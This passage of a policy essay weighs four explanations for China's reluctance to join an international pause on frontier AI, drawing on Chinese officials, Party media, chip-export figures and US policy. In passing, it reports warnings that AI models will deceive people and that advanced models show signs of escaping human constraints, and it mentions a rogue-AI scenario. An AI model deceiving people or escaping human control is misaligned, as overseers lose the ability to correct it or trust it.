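Chinese scientists have gone further. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both help lead China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. So does Xue Lan, who has complained that international agreements on AI are fragmented. The government probably listens to all three because of these positions, but they do not make policy.

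The Communist Party's own publications carry more political weight. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not call for slowing down and isn't government policy, but it shows that Party theorists can now discuss extinction openly, which is perhaps necessary before leaders could defend a pause.

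Chinese companies have kept developing new models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference. Zhipu's Tang Jie showed concern about falling behind when he said the gap with the United States may be widening, but he was not asking anyone to stop development.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. The News International also quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. In the week after Amodei's essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

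MIRI and Su disagree less than they seem to. China could want international rules on AI, as MIRI argues, and still reject a pause designed by its competitors. Neither view establishes whether China would accept a pause on better terms. That depends on why it has not agreed to one so far.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Chinese leaders may not expect superintelligence soon, or may not think it would let one country dominate the others. Xi's comparisons of AI with steam and electricity fit this view, since Britain had steam engines first and other countries caught up. The government's spending fits it too. China's latest five-year plan treats using AI across the economy as a main route to development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent.

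Evidence against this explanation has grown during 2026. China's government included self-improving AI in a safety framework, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the idea was a fantasy. The Qiushi essay also treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility.

But almost all the Chinese statements express fear of losing control of AI, rather than fear of an American victory. Mao Ning came closest to expressing fear of an American victory on 9 December, when a reporter asked about a claim that the CIA was helping American AI companies to stay ahead. She criticised seeking "absolute advantage and technological monopoly", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026). She did not say that such an advantage was achievable, or what would happen to China if the Americans got it.

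Chinese leaders' silence about the fear of a rival's victory matters because that fear should give a trailing state a stronger interest in a pause than the leading state has. They might also have the fear but not voice it, since admitting it would suggest that China expected to lose.

The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the Party probably thinks an American laboratory is the likeliest source, because it believes it has its own companies under control. If so, China would want American companies to slow down but would see less need to restrain its own, and so might not favour a mutual pause.

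### Suspicion of American motives

Chinese leaders have good evidence that some Americans want to use a slowdown to stay ahead. In a paper published in May, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It added that such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for AI development to be paced worldwide. He may have been sincere both times, but an official in Beijing could easily read the second proposal as a continuation of the first.

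American policy gives China further reason for suspicion. In December the US defence bill included two measures aimed at China's technology sector, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Mao accused Congress of "weaponizing trade and tech issues" and said that American intelligence agencies had wrongly treated competition as a security matter. China made much the same argument in 1963, when it called the test ban treaty a way of preserving a monopoly.

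Suspicion is the best documented of the four explanations, because Chinese officials have stated it themselves. But they may not have stated their real motive, since India's papers from 1968 show that a government may choose its public objection for tactical reasons. Suspicion also explains China's response to Amodei better than its response to a halt in general. If Beijing really feared that the United States would lock in its lead, it should be interested in an agreement that let China catch up before both sides stopped.

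### Hopes of catching up

A country that expects to overtake the leader has little reason to stop. Some analysts say China now innovates in AI rather than just imitating, according to Ng and Chan. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing system that links large numbers of its own chips. Moonshot announced there that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be the world's largest open-source model. But size is a poor guide to ability, and Kimi K3 did much worse than the top American models in government tests of hacking skill.

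The evidence on chips suggests the opposite. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time lagged behind one that Nvidia had released in 2022. Feith credited export controls with the gap, so he had a reason to stress it, but his account is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of the two companies' production.

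Chinese leaders may be more optimistic than the figures justify, or may be thinking about the 2030s. They may also value being close behind. Su's phrase about sovereignty suggests that the government wants to avoid depending on foreign AI, even if China never leads. A pause would let China keep its existing models, but could leave it relying for years on models weaker than the leader's.

### Bargaining over the forum and the terms

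China may be open to limits but unwilling to accept them from an American company or without getting something in return. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for talks. The first was that the two sides separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States show that any rules would bind its own companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and submitting it to outside audits.

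The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done much of what the second condition requires. Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another, but had not placed similar restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Illinois will also require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. If CCTV's conditions were sincere, they should be fairly easy to meet.

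The post also mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". Of the Chinese statements, this is the closest to a shared limit on what companies may build, but it came from a broadcaster, so the government can easily disown it.

China's insistence on the UN looks negotiable too. In September Guo argued that the UN should have the main role, yet later that month Xi agreed to a bilateral dialogue with Washington, which a government opposed in principle to settling AI policy between the superpowers would have refused. UN talks also move slowly, which is an advantage for China. A government that wanted to avoid limits altogether could keep asking for a global consensus without ever reaching one.

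China has not said what it would want in return for a pause, which weakens this explanation. A government bargaining over a pause would normally hint at its demands, such as more chips, American methods or time to catch up. CCTV's conditions were for talks about rules rather than for a pause, and neither Xi nor the foreign ministry's spokespeople have said in these exchanges that China would let inspectors into its data centres. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, China has not even proposed a ban.

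### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different behaviour, but several could be true at once, and people in the Chinese government may hold different views.

| If China mainly... | An offer to let it draw level before both stop | A dramatic demonstration of AI's power | Tighter American limits on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts superintelligence | Little interest | Much more interest in a pause | Demands for relief, no new interest in a pause |
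| Suspects American motives | Serious interest | Little change | More suspicion |
| Expects to catch up | Refusal, if it hopes to go on and win | Faster development | More interest in a pause |
| Is bargaining | Interest, with further demands | Higher demands if Washington seems more frightened | Relief becomes part of the price |

The events of autumn 2026 are a partial test of whether doubt about advanced AI had kept China from agreeing to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in was a fairly dramatic demonstration, and Chinese warnings became stronger afterwards, as the Qiushi essay shows. This is consistent with doubt having been an obstacle. But official policy did not change, which suggests either that the incident was not frightening enough or that doubt was never the main obstacle.

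The November restrictions on smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and the use of American models' outputs are another test, but it is too early to know the result. If China had been counting on catching up, it should become more interested in a pause as the restrictions make that harder. Mao's remarks in December contained only protests, but a government that was reconsidering would probably not say so at a press conference.

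An actual offer would be more informative than any of this. American negotiators could use the new dialogue to ask privately whether China would discuss a common limit on AI capability, with inspectors in both countries' data centres. If China asked how the inspections would work, or wanted to discuss where to set the limit, its earlier answers would look like bargaining or suspicion. A refusal would be strong evidence against Alexander's claim as it applies to China. To make the offer, the United States would have to be willing to give up its lead in models, and it has shown no sign of that so far.
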